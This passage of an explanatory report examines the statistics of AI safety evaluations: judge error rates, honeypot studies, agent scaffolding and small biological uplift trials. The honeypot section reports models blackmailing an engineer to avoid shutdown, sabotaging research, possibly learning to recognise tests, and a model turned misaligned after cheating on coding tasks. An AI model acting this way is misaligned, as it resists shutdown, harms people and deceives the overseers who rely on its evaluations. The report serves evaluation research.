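If the judge has the same error rates for both versions of a model, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, this factor is 0.75, so a true fall from 20% to 8% is measured as a fall from 20% to 11%. Understating the benefit of safety training is a fairly safe error. But the judge would equally understate the harm if an update made the model worse, which would make it easier to claim that nothing important had changed.

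False positives distort measured rates most when misbehaviour is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items will produce about as many false detections as true ones. If the judge catches 90% of real cases, when the true rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate will fall from 1% to 0.19%, so a tenfold improvement will appear to be about fivefold.

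Finding no failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when the judge misses some. If the judge catches only one failure in five, 1,000 trials without a flag put an upper limit of about 1.5% on the true failure rate, compared with 0.3% for a judge that misses none. This calculation requires knowing what share of failures the judge catches. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges of agents that handle transactions, concludes that a reported rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

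Lee and colleagues correct for these errors by having people label some of the answers. They use the labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then solve the formula for the true rate. This reduces bias but adds noise. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 answers from each version in the example, and people label 100 bad and 100 acceptable answers from each. The corrected 12-point fall has a standard error of about 4.3 points, compared with 2.1 if the evaluator knew the error rates exactly. Most of the added noise comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so labelling more acceptable answers would help more than labelling more bad ones.

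Labelling answers from both versions of the model is worth the expense because safety training can change the judge's error rates. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time both before and after training, but more subtly afterwards, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If the judge's specificity stays at 0.95, the measured rate of misbehaviour will fall from 22% to 16%.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. The bias in each reported rate is:

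bias = false-positive rate × (1 − true rate) − false-negative rate × true rate

The error in a reported difference is the bias under one condition minus the bias under the other. In the example, the bias is +2 points before training and −4 after it, which produces the false 6-point fall.

Crayton tested an automatic scorer on answers that the same six models gave under different follow-up prompts. The models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and the scorer flagged unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt, but with only 48 answers per prompt, this variation was not statistically significant.

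A separate check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. By the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral prompt. When a different AI model rated the same answers, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer had overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. No human rated the answers, so the second set of labels may also be wrong, but labels from a third AI model also gave a difference of 2.3 points.

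Correcting the scorer's results with the small labelled sample was much less useful than rating the matched answers directly. For another pair of prompts, the correction gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, while direct rating gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. An evaluator who can make only a few hundred careful ratings should probably rate answers to the same scenarios before and after training.

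### Training on cases like the test

A real fall in misbehaviour on a test can be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using "honeypots", fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

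The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three honeypots.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
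| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows of the table did equally well on the honeypots. But training on similar honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in that audit, even though its training examples were ordinary conversations in which the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases close to the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

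Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4 because the two models differ in many other ways.

One explanation is that the model learned how to act in a particular kind of story. It may also have learned to recognise that kind of story as a test, which would make the honeypots a less sensitive measure after training. The models in these experiments had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have memorised it, but they could still have learned to recognise honeypots from thousands of similar examples.

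Other broad training also improved behaviour in the honeypots. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter.

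The size of some of these effects is uncertain. In the advice experiment, a final step in which Claude rewrote the responses to fit the constitution lowered misbehaviour from 19% to about 1%, which the researchers call a 19-fold reduction. If the 1% came from 3 failures in 300 trials, for example, the reduction could plausibly be between about 7-fold and 56-fold. The audit is also Anthropic's own and covers a limited set of failures. Still, the contrast between the honeypot and audit results is good evidence that a before-and-after difference needs to be checked with a second test that doesn't resemble the training material.

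### The same models in different set-ups

Safety training can also fail to carry over from chat to agentic tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training with chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

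*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much the software around a model can change its safety scores. It collected 62,808 responses from six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered the questions directly and inside three kinds of agent software.

The study is stronger because Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance, used the same questions in every set-up and released the code. But Gringras worked alone and built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. The final analysis also departed from the plan in several ways. Gringras added the sycophancy benchmark after discovering that the original questions tested factual knowledge, and excluded 2,696 responses, including 2,000 from the wrong Gemini model, which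 left 60,112 responses.

Some results changed a lot between versions. In a February 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported that models scored 16.2 points higher on the bias benchmark when they answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In the October version of the paper, the gap is 4.8 points. The main result about agent software did not change, and its direction is the same without Opus 4.6.

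That main result concerns "map-reduce" software, which splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers. This software lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two kinds of software each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance as negligible.

Much of the 7.3-point fall probably reflects a problem with the test. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the software usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras restored the options for five models on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. The models were also given an extra instruction to consider the options, which may have helped, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the missing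 options.

The scoring method could change the conclusions too. When Gringras replaced the AI judge with a program that looked for typical words of refusal, four of five exploratory findings appeared, reversed or grew. In the comparison between answer formats, a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so the 19.6-point gap on sycophancy combines any change in the models' answers with the judge's errors.

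The most important result for capability differences is that the same software, map-reduce, lowered one model's resistance to sycophancy and raised another's. Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy in 49.0% of cases when answering directly and 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between them shrank from 38 points to 2.4, which is within the noise. The average over all five models tested on sycophancy rose by only 0.4 points, which hides both changes.

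Gringras did not compare models before and after safety training, and two versions of one model would probably respond more alike than Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. The benchmarks also don't cover dangers such as scheming or help with weapons. But if safety training changes how a model handles a question that arrives in pieces, the training's measured benefit could shrink or grow in the same way. A developer who plans to release a model inside agent software should therefore test the model in that software both before and after safety training, and check that the full question reaches it.

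## Small uplift trials reported with model releases

Tests of a model by itself leave out the person using it, who may ask poor questions, overlook good advice or believe a wrong answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore also measured uplift in trials with human participants. Anthropic's trials have had between 3 and 12 people per group, so the published results are much less certain than they appear.

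### How a trial produces a ratio

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a typical trial. Each group had 8 to 10 outside contractors, who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. A second group also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, and the model's research tools, but received no hints on how to use them. The control group had no AI model because Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023.

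The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that awards points for key steps, and counted critical failures, errors serious enough to stop a plan from working. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic gives the uplift ratio, the second mean divided by the first, as 2.53. The same scores can be reported as a gain of 38 percentage points.

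### The 2024 trials and the dispute over significance

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. In each cohort, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions, while the students given it used the standard version, which refused a request or hit a technical error in about 10% of their conversations. All participants did five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer on a 10-point scale.

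GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that no difference was statistically significant.

RAND had published a similar study a week earlier. According to OpenAI, the RAND study had fewer participants, who worked in teams and for much longer, and it concluded that language models did not yet increase access to dangerous information. The February 2024 forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* presented both studies as evidence of no effect.

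The dispute over OpenAI's result concerns its correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty) for five tasks and two cohorts, a total of 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. If it counted all 50, a difference needed a p-value below 0.001 to be statistically significant.

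Critics argued that this correction hid a real effect. Their best evidence is a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. They can also point out that total accuracy is the obvious main outcome, and that the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when measures are correlated, as accuracy and completeness scores from the same people surely are.

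The correction is defensible because a researcher who picks one of many outcomes after seeing the data can nearly always find something significant, and the footnote does not show that OpenAI had chosen total accuracy in advance. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by naming a single main outcome before the trial.

But the correction also made the trial much more likely to miss a real effect. If GPT-4 truly raised scores by 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, an uncorrected one-sided test with 25 people per group would detect it about 80% of the time. At the 0.001 level, the same test would detect it less than 25% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects, and that in tests of dangerous abilities, missing an effect may be far worse than a false alarm.

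The result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had no effect. If the footnote refers to the biologists' gain of 0.88 points, the standard error was probably between 0.27 and 0.52 points. With a larger standard error, the gain would not have been significant before correction, and with a smaller one, it would have remained significant after correction. On that reading, the 95% confidence interval extends to a gain of at least 1.4 points out of 10. Nobody had established whether a gain of that size would be dangerous.

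Other features of the trial could have biased the result in either direction. GPT-4 had no browsing or data analysis tools, and some participants with access to the model never used it, so the trial may understate how much it could help a determined user. But OpenAI suspected that completeness scores rose partly because language models write at length, while people searching the internet do not always write down everything they find.

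### The uncertainty of a ratio

Anthropic set two thresholds for the Opus 4 trial. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The measured ratio of 2.53 is below both, but the card's text gives no confidence interval for it.

An interval for a ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale. Write m for a group's mean score, s for its standard deviation and n for its size, with A for the control group and B for the group with the model. Then, approximately:

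standard error of ln(ratio) = √(s_A² / (n_A·m_A²) + s_B² / (n_B·m_B²))

Suppose each group had 9 people and an assumed standard deviation of 0.15. With means of 0.25 and 0.63, the two terms under the square root are 0.040 and 0.006, so the standard error of the log ratio is 0.215. For groups this small, the multiplier is 2.12 instead of 1.96. Converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 4.0 for the ratio of the means.

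The interval excludes 1, so Opus 4 almost certainly helped people write higher-scoring plans. But the interval also extends well above 2.8, so the trial cannot show that the uplift was acceptable by Anthropic's standard. If the true ratio were exactly 2.8, a trial of this size would still produce a ratio of 2.53 or less about a third of the time.

Anthropic prints each mean with "± 13%" and does not define the symbol. If it means a standard deviation, the interval for the ratio is about 1.7 to 3.8. If it means the half-width of a 95% interval, the interval for the ratio is about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8 and exclude 1. The symbol is unlikely to mean a standard error, because that would require a standard deviation of about 0.39 in each group, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.25.

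No result could have reached the upper threshold of 5 once the control group had averaged 25%, because even perfect plans from everyone with Opus 4 would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gives an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but if this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible to reach too.

### How the control score changes the ratio

In the worked example, about 86% of the ratio's variance comes from the control group, because both groups have the same standard error and it is a larger proportion of the control group's smaller mean. If the control group had scored one standard error lower, at 20%, the ratio would have been 3.2, above the acceptable limit, even with the same model and the same plans written with it. If the control group had scored one standard error higher, at 30%, the ratio would have been 2.1.

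A low control score produces a large ratio even without any noise. A gain of 38 points is a ratio of 4.8 if the control group scores 10%, and less than 2 if it scores 40%. The rubric also affects the ratio, because it can raise or lower the control score. Suppose 10 of the 100 points are for easy steps that everyone gets right. Deleting those steps would raise the ratio in the Opus 4 trial from 2.5 to 3.5 without changing what the participants can do.

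If the ratio is the main result, the control group should therefore be larger. Anthropic did the opposite in a later trial of Claude Mythos Preview, with 6 people in the control group and 12 using the model. Splitting the 18 people in the worked example the same way would widen the interval from 1.6–4.0 to 1.5–4.3.

A control group that does very well can also hide uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work, some of them with Claude. The company saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Even on a harder pass-or-fail task with four people in each group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if everyone with Claude had passed and everyone without it had failed. Anthropic said the pilot was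 not strong evidence either way.

### Trials from late 2025 onwards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reports a trial in which people with doctorate-level expertise wrote a laboratory protocol. Anthropic decided in advance that an uplift ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important sign of growing capability. The ratio was 1.97, and the group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures.

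The Opus 4.5 card's text gives no group sizes, but Anthropic's later card for Mythos Preview reports 10 people with the model and 11 without. If the standard deviations were again 0.15, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.4 to 2.7, so the trial could not determine whether the true ratio was above or below 2.

The table lists the main trials for which the companies describe a numerical result, a threshold or a control group. None of the accompanying texts gives a confidence interval for the uplift.

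| Model tested | People with the model / without | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 25 / 25 in each of two cohorts | +0.88 and +0.25 points out of 10 | No agreed threshold for the gain |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 8–10 / 8–10 | Ratio of 2.53 | 2.8 and 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 10 / 11 | Ratio of 1.97; 5.8 critical failures | Above 2, or fewer than 4.5 failures |
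| Claude Mythos Preview, protocol trial, April 2026 | 12 / 6 | 4.3 critical failures | Fewer than 1.8 failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview, scenario trial, April 2026 | 10 / no control group described | No plan both strongly uplifted and likely to succeed | One such plan |
| Claude Mythos 5, chemistry trial, June 2026 | 7 / 3 | Ratings mostly at "moderate" uplift | None given |

Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, which made it much harder to reach. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 failures would have counted as an important sign under the old threshold but was far from the new one. Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might revise the thresholds, and it justified the new one by noting that the protocol was already known and published. By then it was using the trial as evidence about known weapons, for which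 it already planned strong safeguards. The difference between 4.3 and 4.5 is also too small to mean much. Even if individual counts had a standard deviation of only one failure, the 95% interval around 4.3 would run from about 3.7 to 4.9.

In the second Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists wrote plans with the model and outside experts judged how much it had helped. The trial had no control group, so the experts had to guess what the participants would have written alone. None of the biologists produced a dangerous plan, but this is also weak evidence, because ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

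Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports "significant uplift" in chemistry over a control group of three people. With only three people, the 95% confidence interval for the control group's mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. In a separate trial, five teams of three wrote attack scenarios with the model, and all five scenarios had critical gaps.

Later trials increasingly involve experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so the open question is whether a model can replace or speed up experts. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, each working with a specialist in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general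 biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. But if all six teams had been equally good, teams with a general biologist would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift directly.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1, a slightly more capable model. This time the specialists did marginally better. The change in result is more likely due to differences between a handful of teams than to specialist knowledge mattering more with the better model.

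### Why the ratios do not form a trend

Opus 4 has two published uplift ratios, 2.53 from the trial with contractors and 1.82 from a protocol trial with experts. A chart that used 2.53 for Opus 4 and the 1.97 from November 2025 for Opus 4.5 would show uplift falling, although Anthropic found Opus 4.5 considerably more helpful to experts than earlier models.

Even the two expert trials are hard to compare. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. Dividing the score of each group that used a model by its published ratio implies that the control groups scored about 27% and 34%, respectively. Anthropic rightly compared each group with the control group from its own trial, because the extra time probably helped the people with the model too. As a result, the change in the ratio from 1.82 to 1.97 reflects different control groups as well as different models.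 Using the older control score for Opus 4.5 would have raised its ratio to 2.4, well over the threshold of 2.

Changes in grading cause similar problems. When Deloitte updated its rubric for the contractor trial, Anthropic had to restate Claude Sonnet 3.7's ratio as 1.53 before comparing it with those of the new models.

Comparisons within one trial are more reliable. In the contractor trial, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, so people with Opus 4 scored 1.5 times as high. This ratio doesn't depend on the control group, and its 95% interval is about 1.1 to 2.0 under the same assumptions as before. However, the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably less capable than the released model.

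### Small trials in a precautionary decision

Companies have good reasons to keep these trials small. The trials are expensive, and OpenAI also limited its sample because every participant learns something about making biological threats. Researchers later recruited 153 people for a laboratory trial, but a company may have to decide whether to release a model long before a study of that size is finished.

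A small trial can still be useful if the company treats uncertainty as a reason for caution, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The measured ratio was below the acceptable limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out dangerous uplift and released the model with stronger protections. Expert testers had also noted a substantially increased risk in parts of the process, and the model had done much better than its predecessor on automated virology tasks. Anthropic released Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70, under its ordinary protections.

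Those decisions match a rule of adding protections unless the upper end of the interval is below the limit. With the assumed standard deviations, the upper end is 4.0 for Opus 4 and almost exactly 2.8 for Sonnet 4. The rule makes unnecessary protections more likely, but these mainly cost money and inconvenience legitimate users, whereas missing a real danger could lead to many deaths.

Accepting more false alarms also makes a small trial much more sensitive. In the earlier example of a true effect of 0.7 standard deviations and 25 people per group, allowing a 20% chance of a false alarm instead of 5% raises the chance of detecting the effect from about 80% to 95%. This trade-off would suit OpenAI's stated aim of a "tripwire", an early warning that prompts further tests.

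The case for small trials is much weaker when a company uses one to show that a model is safe. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross its next danger threshold, though it said this was "less clear" than it would have liked. The ratio of 1.97 could not support that conclusion, because the interval extends to about 2.7. To rule out a ratio of 2, the upper end of the interval would have to be below 2, as in a non-inferiority test. With the same standard deviations and a true ratio of 1.97, that would take thousands of people per group.

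## Randomised trials of uplift in the laboratory and on benchmarks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It had 153 participants, far more than any of Anthropic's trials, but was still too small to answer its main question.

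### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

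The laboratory provided equipment and materials but almost no instructions. Participants had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used low-risk materials to imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus.

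The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them, and people who dropped out counted as failures. The risk ratio in the table is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's.

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
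| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

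The best evidence of uplift comes from cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates had a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded, with a p-value of 0.025. That result is weaker than it looks because the test was one-sided, checking only for a benefit from AI, and the researchers did not correct for testing four tasks separately. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. Attendance could also depend on how well the work was going, so leaving out people who attended fewer sessions can make the groups less comparable.

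### Why the outcomes differ

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing the core is the product of the chances for each task. Few people succeed, so one or two lucky participants can change the result.

The main outcome depends heavily on which group happened to get the most able participants, because success was concentrated in a few people who did well at everything. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success at virus production and cloning had otherwise been unrelated, about two people in each group would have completed the core. But five of the nine people who produced the virus in the internet group also succeeded at cloning and so completed the core, compared with four of 14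 in the AI group.

The results favour AI more when measured by progress through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and in 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, which would fit a count of the core tasks alone.) The steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent coin flips, in which case one this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 180,000 trials. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

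Some of that progress may be worth little. In the cloning task, the AI group requested materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

The definition of success also affects the results. In the AI group, 14 people passed the final test for virus production, but only ten reached the supposedly easier milestone. The two tests measured different things, and the researchers lowered the threshold for the final test to a fifth of its original level after the participants finished. They did so because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original threshold. They made the change before learning who was in which group, so it could not have been designed to favour either one, but the success rates in the table would have been different without it.

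### What the pooled estimate can support

Because there were so few successes on the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so data from each task inform the estimates for the others. It also allows for differences in participants' skill. The estimated risk ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.) For a hypothetical new task of a similar kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

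The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the main outcome only by coincidence. The main outcome's interval is for completing all three core tasks, while this one is for a "typical" task, and 217 of the 279 successes used to estimate it came from pipetting and cell culture. Five tasks also provide very little data on how much AI's effect varies between tasks, so the interval for a sixth depends partly on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

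The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data. They compared four models and picked the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting, although the runner-up scored almost as well. All four gave similar pooled estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks differed more.

The pooled estimate is a reasonable best guess, and it makes a threefold effect on a typical task unlikely for novices like these using models from mid-2025. It doesn't establish that AI helped, because the statistical model gives a probability of about 14% that the effect on a new task is zero or negative. A developer couldn't cite the trial as proof of negligible uplift either, because both intervals include a doubling of the success rate.

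### How the trial lost its power

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, about 75 people per group would then give 90% power.

Their assumption for cell culture was accurate. They expected 53% of the internet group to succeed, and 55% did. They overestimated success on the hard tasks, expecting 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, when the actual rates were 18% and 12%. This left the main outcome close to its minimum.

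Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate of 12.3% in the AI group) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (17.4%). These power figures may be too high, because the trial used Fisher's exact test, which is conservative when successes are rare. A direct calculation for that test gives roughly 25% and 60%. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, and it had four.

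The trial would have needed about 440 people per group to keep 90% power to detect a doubling of the odds from a success rate of 6.6%. Trials could instead use easier tasks or run longer, so that more people succeed. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots to estimate the success rate before the main trial.

### What forecasters expected

Others shared the planners' optimism. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known.

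| | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The order changes when the forecasts are compared on the ratio of success with AI to success without it. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the later model's estimate for the core tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2. The virologists seem to have greatly overestimated novices' ability but not the relative benefit of AI.

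Even if the median forecasts had been right, the trial would have had only about 77% power. A trial whose sample size is based on a single optimistic guess can therefore lose much of its power even when AI helps a lot.

The trial is much better evidence about how often novices succeed than about how much AI helps them. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the group's success rate, well below the forecast of 27%. Forecasters therefore had good reason to lower their estimates of what novices with AI could do in eight weeks.

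Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

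The median forecast for the AI group was only 7% for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% for a repeat in 2030. A trial of the same size would usually fail to detect an increase from 6.6% to 11%. If those forecasts are right, repeating the same design could produce repeated null results while uplift slowly grew.

### One step, counted two ways

Some people concluded from the trial's low success rates that novices mainly lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from experience and is hard to convey in text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) challenges that conclusion. The analysis, by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, used the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

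They looked at an early step in the cloning task, in which participants had to pick the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them. This step takes place entirely on a computer, so one might expect a language model to help with it. In the original data, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed at the whole task, which suggested that most failures happened during the physical lab work.

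But the original coding gave people credit if the correct fragments were anywhere in their request, and many had asked for several fragments. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right fragments with the wrong method. Only 29 had a combination and method that could work.

This raises the apparent success rate at the bench from 12 out of 56 (21%) to 12 out of 29 (41%). At the higher rate, bad advice looks about as important an obstacle as manual skill, which had looked like the main one.

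Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as the highest the rate could be, because people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed at the bench even with the right ones. Classifying people by their last attempt could also push the figure up, because anyone who succeeded must have ended on a correct combination, while someone who made a manual error with the right fragments may have blamed the fragments and switched to wrong ones. The 95% interval is wide, from about 26% to 59%, because there were only 29 people.

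The recoding doesn't change the trial's main result, which depended on laboratory measurements of what participants produced. It also doesn't measure uplift, because the counts cover only the AI group. Researchers would need to code both groups' notebooks in the same way to learn whether AI led people to better or worse choices than the internet did. Other trials should record what participants did at each step, as well as whether the right answer appeared somewhere in what they asked for.

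### Would newer models help more?

Rodriguez and colleagues expect larger uplift from newer models. They report that models from mid-2025 made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models performed much worse on badly written prompts. Both differences matter for novices, who often can't tell that an answer is wrong and may leave out information that the model needs.

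The argument is plausible, but it is about the quality of advice. Even if a model can answer an old question correctly, a person trying to finish the task still has to ask the question, trust the answer and put it into practice.

Even if newer models helped more people complete the cloning task, the next step, virus production, could limit the benefit. If the models had led all 60 people to a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. But only 14 people in the AI group succeeded at virus production. If nothing else changed, at most 14 of 77 (18%) could have completed all three core tasks, only one more than the 13 needed for a significant result. Better advice might help with virus production too, but testing that would require a new trial.

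Results from new trials will probably keep appearing after the models they test have been replaced. In METR (2026), a senior researcher on one such trial reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Adding another model to an existing trial is fairly cheap, so the researcher proposes testing several models at once, perhaps twice a year, and using the results to check the faster benchmark tests that companies run on each release.

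### A fourfold effect on benchmarks

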